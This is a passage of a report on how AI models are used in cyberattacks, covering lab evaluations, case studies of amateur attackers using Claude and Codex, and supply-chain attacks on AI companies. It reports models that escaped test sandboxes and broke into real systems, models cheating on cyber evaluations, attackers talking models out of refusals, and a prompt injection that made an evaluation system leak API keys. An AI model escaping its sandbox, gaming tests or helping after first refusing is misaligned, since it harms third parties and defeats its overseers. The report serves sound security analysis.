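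Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies from April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average. This increase doesn't show how much better the model was at finding flaws, because the programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

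Two maintainers of open-source software got very different results from AI vulnerability scanning. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service in October 2026, although he had already fixed everything that OpenAI's equivalent service found earlier in the year. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the maintainer, who writes as pancake, says he could test every report and spotted no false alarms. Much of the difference probably comes from the software. Curl's developers had used several AI scanners before, whereas radare2 has over a million lines of code and one main maintainer with limited time. The scanner used on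 radare2 had also had six more months of development. An attacker with a similar model would find far more vulnerabilities in neglected software than in software that experts have already searched thoroughly.

The best test of whether models can discover flaws is one in which nobody has planted any. Irregular gives models current software and devices and an objective, such as running code on the target. GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 objectives (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the 86 required only known flaws, but GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular sorts the objectives by expected difficulty, and neither model met any in the hardest category. These difficulty ratings are rough, since GPT-6 Astra met 39% of the "hard" objectives and 30% of the "medium" ones.

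Anthropic has reported further gains in its later models. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview, and in September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models yet for cyber tasks. In November it reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, which is open to all users but has strong cyber safeguards. Organisations must apply to use Mythos.

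The most recent work is on logic bugs, in which a program breaks its intended rules without crashing. Automated tools usually miss these bugs because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. If this holds more widely, elaborate set-ups designed by experts may add less than expected, which would narrow the gap between what experts and amateurs can get from the same model.

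### What changes when someone is defending

Almost all these tests, including those on AISI's ranges, took place on systems with no active defenders. AISI's ranges also have no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacks begin with the intruder already inside the network. Real companies vary widely in how closely they watch their systems, and this can greatly affect a long attack.

Suppose that each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then removed the attacker. Mythos Preview completed the range 60% of the time without defenders. If the chances are independent, its success rate would fall to

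0.60 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would be 43%, and with a 10% chance, 2%. These detection rates are invented, but they show why a score on an undefended network doesn't apply to a defended one. An attacker on an undefended network can also try again after failing. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did on "Cooling Tower", has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. In a defended network, the first failure may alert the staff and make later attempts harder.

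Models seem to be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. In a set of shorter exercises, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion, which involves getting past security measures unnoticed, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An amateur would struggle to make up for this weakness, because knowing what defenders notice takes experience.

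Designers of practice systems also often point the agent towards the weakness. In a comparison that used older models, reported by SC Media, agents did well with a clear target and worse when they had to search widely. One agent took about 500 actions over an hour without finding the weakness, while a human analyst gained full access in about five minutes. Irregular's tests without planted flaws suggest that newer models search much better, although the firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

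Several features of the tests may make models look less capable than they are. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per flaw and no specialised tools, and AISI thinks models would probably do better on its ranges with a larger computing budget. A patient attacker would not face those limits. But some scores may be too high because models take shortcuts that exist only in a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

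Better tests would put a defender in the network. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied agents in contests where they attacked and defended at the same time, and noted that the usual benchmarks don't measure defence. RAND and AISI now want active defenders in their tests. RAND points out that such tests are harder and more expensive to build, and their results will depend on how skilled the defenders are.

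Some models have attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's models also left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the targets weren't chosen to be representative, but they show that some real organisations were no safer than the practice systems. Anthropic's models ran without the cyber safeguards in its public versions, so an amateur with an ordinary account might not have got the same help.

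## Case reports of unskilled attackers who used AI

Attackers outside the laboratory mostly have to use public models, with safeguards on, against systems not built for practice. Some have still broken into real organisations, and investigators have called several of them unskilled. Investigators usually infer this from logs or police interviews, and the description fits some of these attackers much better than others.

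### An attacker who left the details to Claude

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware research group OALABS, is the most detailed record of an apparently unskilled attacker. The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, mostly Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

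Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often gave Claude only a vague instruction. Claude then looked up what the target exposed to the internet, identified possible vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it had got in and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report that included an estimate of the stolen data's value. The researchers concluded that the agent provided much of the structure and technical work that the attacker seemed to lack.

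The attacker's handling of his own security is better evidence of ignorance than his vague instructions, which an expert who trusted the agent might also give. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Ethiopia. They could read all this only because he ran the agents on a server whose owner could find the agents.

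He had some experience, however. He seems to have regularly taken over other people's Claude installations and moved them to new servers. The one he used most had belonged to a software developer. An intruder entered the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker had a copy of the whole machine.

The logs contain no evidence that he made any money. According to Heal Security, he took an encrypted wallet from a system holding nearly 70 bitcoin, but nothing confirms that he accessed the funds. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude refused nine requests and Codex one, mostly when he wanted to profit from stolen data, and he got round most of these refusals. OALABS notes that the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least one generation old, which may have made them more willing to help. The lack of recorded profit fits the view of Hughes and colleagues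 that cashing out is harder than coding. But the logs end when the server's owner discovered him, so they would not include a later sale.

### Japanese teenagers who could already program

Tokyo police have linked ChatGPT to several attacks by teenagers. Most of the suspects had been programming for years, though news coverage can give the impression that they were children with no skills.

In February 2025 police arrested three boys, aged 14 to 16, for ordering phone lines in other people's names from Rakuten Mobile, a large Japanese phone company. According to The Japan Times (2025), the boys obtained at least about 2,500 lines in about six months and sold them for cryptocurrency worth roughly ¥7.5 million (about $50,000). They had bought customers' passwords from someone they met on the messaging app Telegram, and police found about 3.3 billion sets of login details on their computers.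 The 16-year-old led development of a program that logged in and ordered the lines automatically. They used ChatGPT to make the scheme more efficient, according to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT to steal over 1,000*. One boy said he wanted attention on social media for a sophisticated crime.

The boys didn't need an exploit, because existing Rakuten Mobile customers could order another line with only a login and password, without showing identity documents again. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described this in a formal warning it later sent the company, *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について（指導）* (2025). The group had obtained customer IDs for at least 7,002 lines belonging to 4,609 people. The same logins gave access to pages showing whom customers had called, and the ministry reprimanded Rakuten Mobile for taking more than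 three months to report this.

The attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, needed more technical skill. Police say that over three days in January 2025 a 17-year-old from Osaka sent fraudulent commands to the server behind the chain's app and extracted about 7.25 million membership records. He had used ChatGPT to help make the program that sent the commands. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he began programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. The company had to suspend some of the app's functions. Police have not confirmed any misuse of the data.

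He announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. Police came across his role while investigating another group of minors. They first arrested him in November 2025 for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card, and in December they arrested him again over the cyberattack. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun.

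Police made a second arrest in July 2026. The suspect, now 18, had taught himself to program from about the third grade and had once finished third in a cybersecurity competition, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. He denies some of the allegations. The Osaka boy's program had circulated in a group chat, and the authorities think others may have taken part, including a boy then in the sixth grade. If so, the sixth grader may be the closest to an amateur among the suspects, and he would have been using a friend's program, much as script kiddies used other people's programs in the 1990s.

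The third case concerns Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. In July 2026 police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 customers' accounts on 4 November 2025. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he had been programming since about the fourth grade and found the vulnerability himself by studying the traffic between his computer and the service. Police say he then used ChatGPT to create the program that cancelled the accounts. But the boy, as quoted by Hiru News, said he had written the code himself, found it slow, and asked ChatGPT to help finish it in another programming language.

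The cancellations took place over 3 hours and 46 minutes, or 226 minutes, so the average rate was

46,812 ÷ 226 ≈ 207 accounts a minute.

If the boy's account is right, ChatGPT gave him throughput uplift rather than a new ability. Speed mattered because the company was blocking his access, and he changed his internet address about 30 times to get back in. Investigators still traced him through communication records, according to Antoniuk in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. The operator said it had to close the service for more than a month while it repaired its systems and refunded customers.

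Teenagers were hacking Japanese organisations long before chatbots could help them. In *JP*, the blogger Dissent (2016) relayed a news report that police suspected a 17-year-old of taking about 210,000 files from a school system in Saga. In 2024, 72 suspects in unauthorised access cases nationwide were aged 14 to 19, or 27.8% of the total, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025). Suspects of all ages mostly exploited poorly chosen or poorly managed passwords. With dozens of teenage suspects a year and a chatbot on most teenagers' phones, police would find that some suspects had used ChatGPT even if it made no difference to the outcome.

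A man from Kawasaki was more of an amateur than any of these boys. He had no work experience in IT, according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). In March 2023 he used several AI services to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment to unlock them. He told police that he wanted to make money easily. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. He was convicted of creating the program, and nothing in the charge indicates that he could have got it onto anyone's computer. He obtained only one component of an attack, while the boys, who needed less from the AI, carried out whole attacks.

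### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in without exploiting a software flaw, because the firewalls had control pages that anyone online could reach, weak passwords and no second check at login. The attacker was probably one person or a small group, and was apparently after money.

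AI helped at every stage. It wrote programs to find devices and sort the stolen settings, and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to reach the remaining machines. The investigators say that this much custom software would normally point to a well-funded development team.

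AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine work, but could not compile a custom exploit, work out why one had failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. The attacker still managed to copy the entire database of login credentials at several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting data, but the investigators don't report that ransomware followed.

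The attacker failed against better-protected targets. The attacker's own notes list repeated failures because the owner had installed the fix, had closed the connection or was running a version without the flaw. The notes describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually gave up on such systems and looked for easier ones.

The attacker left the plans, the stolen passwords and the source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators found them.

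Some retellings understate the attacker's skill and exaggerate the scale of the attack. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* describes the attacker as having "zero coding skills", which contradicts Amazon's assessment. The attacker broke into 600 devices, not 600 companies, and Amazon saw signs that some organisations had several compromised devices. The same article mentions a failed attempt with Claude Code in December, so the attacker had apparently been practising for some weeks before the successful campaign.

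### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Some criminals sell hacking tools instead of breaking in themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which covers misuse of the company's own products, describes a UK-based seller who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for disguising programs from antivirus software $1,200. Anthropic says the seller appeared unable to write or debug the encryption or the parts that evade security software without Claude.

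Anthropic banned the account but doesn't say how many buyers or victims there were, so the damage is unknown. It judged the seller's ability from conversations that outsiders can't check. Heavy use of AI is also weak evidence of low skill, because people who constantly ask for help may still be able to manage without it. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the internals of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software.

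Sellers like this one could matter more than their own abilities suggest. If the kits worked, one seller who depended on AI could equip many amateurs who had never used AI for hacking.

### Two intruders who may not have been unskilled

In two larger cases, it is much harder to tell what the attacker could have done without AI. The Israeli security firm Gambit Security investigated the first, a series of break-ins at Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* summarises the firm's findings that one person broke into nine agencies and reached 195 million taxpayer records and 220 million civil records in Mexico City. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so these figures count records rather than people.

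The attacker gave Claude Code 1,088 instructions in 34 sessions, which led it to run 5,317 commands. That is about 32 instructions per session and five commands per instruction, so the attacker was directing Claude Code throughout. Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed data from 305 internal servers and wrote 2,597 reports on them, which spared the attacker days or weeks of reading.

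Other details suggest the attacker was experienced. The attacker started by giving the AI a 1,084-line hacking manual, and used a custom 17,550-line program to send the stolen data for analysis. An amateur could not have written either without help, but the attacker could have copied the manual, and AI can now write a long program in an afternoon. The recovered files also included exploits for 20 known flaws.

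Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and the descriptions conflict. Check Point Research (2026) treats the case as crime for money. Dataconomy reports that Gambit Security thought a foreign government might be involved. Dataconomy also takes the automation of complex tasks as a sign of high technical proficiency, but this inference is doubtful because the agent's purpose was to automate such tasks.

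The extent of the damage is also in dispute. Gambit Security at first counted ten agencies and a financial institution, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*. SC Media reported that the tax authority, the electoral institute and the state of Jalisco all denied that their systems had been breached. Researchers discovered the attack because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*. Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied, and Anthropic later banned the accounts (company response quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, 2026).

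The second case involves a hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), another company report on its own products, describes a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Few other case reports give both the number of targets and the number of victims. This success rate may overstate the attacker's ability, because the attacker chose the 42 organisations, perhaps after a first look had shown them to be weak.

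The attacker took party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, students' applications and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker then combined this data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into the kind of threat that states pose, and more generally that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. But this hacktivist built a program to find API keys that other people had left exposed, and used those keys for the whole month-long campaign. The hacktivist also got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and developed the exploit with Claude's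 help. Anthropic doesn't describe anything this person did before using AI, so it's unknown how much AI added to their abilities.

The search service was mostly ordinary software engineering, which points to a problem with the word "unskilled". A good programmer who has never attacked anything is an amateur hacker, but is much better able than a beginner to direct an agent and notice when it goes wrong. The hacktivist may have been such a programmer, and the boys in Japan were too, to a lesser degree, before their first attacks.

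Youth and working alone are also unreliable signs of low skill. Anthropic found that two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described a lone criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in a month and sometimes demanded $500,000 or more. The criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, which a novice would have struggled to choose.

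### Easy targets and known flaws

Most of these victims had left an easy way in. The boys who broke into Rakuten Mobile used purchased passwords, and the firewall attacker exploited weak ones. Gambit Security's researchers say the Mexican agencies had neglected updates and passwords, and the attacker in the OALABS case exploited known flaws. Anthropic says that even in its cases, which include state espionage, the methods were familiar and AI mainly changed the effort needed to use them.

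The exceptions are the Bandai Channel boy, who found a flaw that the company had evidently missed, the Kaikatsu Club suspects, who apparently did too, and the hacktivist, who used an undocumented flaw. Both Japanese attacks involved people with years of programming experience, and the hacktivist may have had as much. The attackers who were most plausibly unskilled got in through known flaws or passwords, or didn't get in anywhere. As of mid-2026, therefore, none of these cases clearly shows an amateur using AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

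That may not hold for long. These attackers mostly used models weaker than the best available at the time, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the period to August 2026.

The cases also differ in how much the attacker had to understand. The firewall attacker got plans and code from AI but could not fix an exploit when it failed. The man in the OALABS case had an agent write the exploits, and the agent could test its own work. He broke into 14 companies, though he apparently knew less than the firewall attacker. Two attackers are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is consistent with RAND's retest.

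### Careless attackers leave the most evidence

Nearly all these attackers concealed themselves badly, but we can't conclude that amateurs with AI usually do, because most of these cases became public through the attacker's carelessness. Someone who used the same agent on a private machine and deleted the logs would not appear here. Generalizing from these cases would be survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

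An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people use AI to break into companies, of whom 300 are amateurs and 700 are experienced. Suppose that 20% of the amateurs leave their logs where an investigator finds them, but only 2% of the experienced attackers do. Investigators would then recover

300 × 0.20 = 60 sets of logs from amateurs, and

700 × 0.02 = 14 from experienced attackers.

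Amateurs would account for 60 of the 74 sets, or 81%, although they were only 30% of the attackers. A reader of the logs would conclude that AI-assisted hackers were mainly amateurs, even though professionals did most of the hacking.

Experienced attackers also slip up. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, has collected many prompt logs that attackers left on exposed machines, which it says was possible because "actors make mistakes". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers had all levels of skill and that some had used AI to write very sophisticated code.

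Anthropic's cases avoid part of this problem, because the company can examine its customers' sessions whether or not they are careful. Its September 2026 report includes many more capable attackers than the recovered logs do, among them suspected state spies, as we would expect if the logs came mostly from careless attackers. But Anthropic can't see attackers who use other companies' models or run open-weight ones, and it says it picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. Police records are also skewed, because they include only suspects the police could trace, and a teenager who announces an attack on social media is easier to trace than most attackers.

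Failed attacks are the hardest to observe, because an amateur who spends a weekend with an AI agent and breaks into nothing leaves no victim to call the police and gives security firms little reason to publish. Amazon's report is valuable partly because the attacker's notes also recorded failures. Those notes make the finding that well-kept systems resisted attack more reliable than anything the cases suggest about concealment. The other published cases would look the same whether ten or a thousand amateurs failed for each one who succeeded.

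## Attacks by people on AI companies and their suppliers

AI companies hold several things worth stealing. The files that make up a trained model are probably the most valuable, because a thief could run the model without paying for access and without the developer's safeguards. An unreleased model is even more attractive because nobody can buy access to it. Thieves can also sell, or threaten to publish, a developer's source code, training methods and customer data.

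API keys are worth less, but there are far more of them and they are much easier to steal. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a key, use it for computing at the owner's expense, and hide behind it, because the attack appears to come from the key's owner. For a lone attacker, the free computing may matter least. The criminals in Sanabria's account spent roughly $50 for each company they broke into, so thirty break-ins would have cost about $1,500, a small sum next to a ransom. Cover is harder to buy. If the provider notices an attack and blocks the key, the owner loses access and the attacker moves on to another key.

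Some attackers want the models themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed groups, but frequent attempts to copy models through distillation, which means sending a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation doesn't require a break-in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google's researchers found that spies and extortion gangs increasingly went after private AI research and models between April and June. The targets included medical and military research institutions as well as AI companies.

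An attacker might target a frontier developer's own systems or the companies connected to it. Some companies host its models, test them, supply training data or resell access, and many software firms connect to the models through open-source tools. Many of these businesses hold API keys, and some have confidential information about the developer. A news story about a hacked "AI company" may be about any of them, and a break-in at a supplier doesn't necessarily mean that the intruder reached the developer.

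### A criminal looking for an unreleased Claude model

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50020 for a Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. Anthropic says that in one of those break-ins, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The criminal then targeted the AI industry. One AI vendor ran evaluations with an automated system, and the criminal planted malicious instructions that caused the system to disclose its credentials, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. The criminal's attack tools automatically switched to the stolen keys, so the vendor was paying for continued attacks on itself and on unrelated targets.

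In about four days, the criminal used similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies, adapting them slightly each time. AI agents searched several parts of a target at once, and the criminal's system then checked whether the weaknesses they reported gave real access. The criminal was after a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it. Anthropic says they all failed and that the stolen keys came from its customers, not its own systems.

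Thirty companies in four days is seven or eight a day, which would be a lot for one person working by hand. The case is good evidence that AI lets an experienced criminal attack more targets. It shows little about amateurs, because this criminal had already carried out a large theft and also ran schemes to mass-produce verified accounts and hijack other people's identity checks.

Anthropic is the only known source for the case. It doesn't name the vendor or the thirty companies, or say how many of the companies lost anything, so readers can't work out a success rate. Anthropic is well placed to know whether an outsider used its unreleased model, but it has a commercial reason to stress that its defences held.

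### TeamPCP and the LiteLLM package

GTG-50020 had to attack each company separately. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches many organisations at once by adding malicious code to a product they all install. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP did this to LiteLLM, a free tool that lets software developers use models from several AI companies through one connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. The number of users is much smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

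TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free scanner that as many as 10,000 companies use to check their software for weaknesses. The group obtained a key to Trivy's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and released malicious versions of the scanner. It attacked Trivy on 19 March and tools made by the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, and TeamPCP found the keys to the account from which the developers published their software. On 24 March the group released two infected versions of LiteLLM, which searched for passwords and keys on the computers that installed them. One user noticed quickly because the malware crashed their computer.

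"This attack wasn't highly sophisticated at all but it was initially effective," a spokesperson for the group said in Forbes' *These Hackers Launched A ‘Nightmare’ Attack On AI Developers* (2026). The spokesperson thought it had worked because many AI developers install tools such as LiteLLM without checking them. By this account, the group's members are teenagers and young adults who turned to crime because they couldn't find paid work. They make money mainly by selling access to victims' networks, and sometimes by taking a share of a ransom or extorting a company directly.

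AI played a part in the attack, but it is hard to say how large. TeamPCP used an AI agent to trick Trivy into handing over the GitHub key, which made the later break-ins possible. The spokesperson wouldn't name the tool the group had used to find Trivy's weakness. The group also used Claude to build some of the components that spread the malware, but not to look for further vulnerabilities. Forbes confirmed that it was talking to a member of TeamPCP, but had only the group's word for how it had used AI.

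Police describe TeamPCP very differently. A police commander called it a "sophisticated international cyber crime syndicate" at a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being "principal participants" in the group. No court has yet tested the charges. Australian investigators estimate that the group's campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*.

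Both descriptions could be accurate, since a simple method can support a well-organised business. Both could also be slanted, because a hacker may enjoy mocking the victims' security and police may want an arrest to look important. The crash that exposed the LiteLLM attack was the kind of mistake beginners make, but experienced programmers make such mistakes too. Neither account shows what the members could do before they had AI. Young people without jobs may still have years of practice, as the Japanese teenagers did.

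TeamPCP also published the source code of its malware, and copycats soon adopted it, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions. Amateurs who use that code may not need AI to carry out similar attacks.

### From LiteLLM to Mythos Preview

The LiteLLM attack led to a break-in at Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI companies, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to Tom's Hardware, a different group, Lapsus$, deliberately targeted Mercor and used the LiteLLM compromise to get in. The group allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

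The data included personal information about the people Mercor had recruited, and possibly details of how its customers train their models. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

Some of the leaked information then helped outsiders get into Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. According to The Next Web, which cites a Bloomberg report, members of a private Discord group guessed the model's web address on the day it was announced, from what they knew of Anthropic's naming habits. The group looks for information about unreleased models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group combined that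 member's access with knowledge from the Mercor breach. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group had reportedly been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. If that is right, people can use a restricted model without permission for some time before the developer stops them. This slightly weakens Anthropic's assurance about GTG-50020, although that criminal was after a different model and Anthropic had studied the attempts closely.

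The Discord group got in using a contractor's access, leaked information and a good guess, although its members are sometimes described as hackers. None of the accounts of the break-in mentions AI help. An amateur with a friend in that contractor's job could have done the same in 2016.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Some criminal groups now steal only access to AI from their victims, according to Anthropic. They sell keys and logged-in sessions to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to models. The resellers use each stolen key until it stops working, then replace it.

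Many of the keys come from customers who mistakenly left them in public code, websites or phone apps. One French-speaking member of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials. Other attackers steal keys during break-ins. In one case, a ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

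Google's researchers have seen the same trade. They found a server that criminals used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them API keys for AI services, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They also found that TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, sells credentials for AI tools to other criminals. In another case, a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. An earlier Google report described how TeamPCP made money from stolen cloud and GitHub credentials by partnering with ransomware gangs, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

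An amateur can use a stolen key to get around account bans and, to some extent, identity checks, but not refusals, because the model is the same. Buying a key is also risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also installed a program that stole their real Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. Another operation's malware stayed on its victims' computers and collected their new logins after they had reset the old ones. Inexperienced hackers may be especially likely to miss such tricks.

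### Break-ins at the developers themselves

Attacks on suppliers have reached some AI developers' own systems. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP put malware in TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites, which stole credentials from programmers who installed the affected packages. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI's statement doesn't name the attackers, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to TeamPCP.

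OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. But the affected code repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them and required Mac users to update their apps. It had been introducing new protections after an earlier supply-chain incident, but the two devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. OpenAI has a great deal of money and skilled staff, but like many ordinary companies, it was exposed because it had not finished updating its machines.

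The same campaign also affected the French developer Mistral AI. The attackers briefly published infected versions of the packages that customers use to connect to its models. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. Some of the infected packages were harmless because the file they were meant to run didn't exist.

TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more. It offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at up to $25,000 and said they covered training and other work on models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed that the group had got into a code management system, but said its core code, hosted services, user data and research systems were unaffected. The low price suggests that the sellers didn't think they had the company's most valuable secrets or wanted a quick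 sale. Later that month, TeamPCP also listed internal source code from GitHub for sale, and GitHub began an investigation (The Hacker News, 2026).

In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the design of the company's AI technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. This earlier breach did not involve today's AI agents. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only when the press reported it the following year. The intruder is not believed to have taken training data, algorithms or customer data.

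In September 2026, professional researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). This is the clearest case of people using AI to get into a frontier developer. OpenAI's models, not a human attacker, carried out another well-known break-in of 2026, which Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made public in July. No public report describes anyone stealing a frontier developer's model files.

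### If hacking were easy, would amateurs have broken in by now?

No amateur break-in at a frontier developer has been confirmed, which may look like evidence that hacking is still hard. These companies are famous, rich and controversial, so if AI let amateurs break into companies, somebody would supposedly have broken into OpenAI or Anthropic and everyone would know. This argument assumes that many amateurs would try, that a success would become public, and that frontier developers are fairly typical targets.

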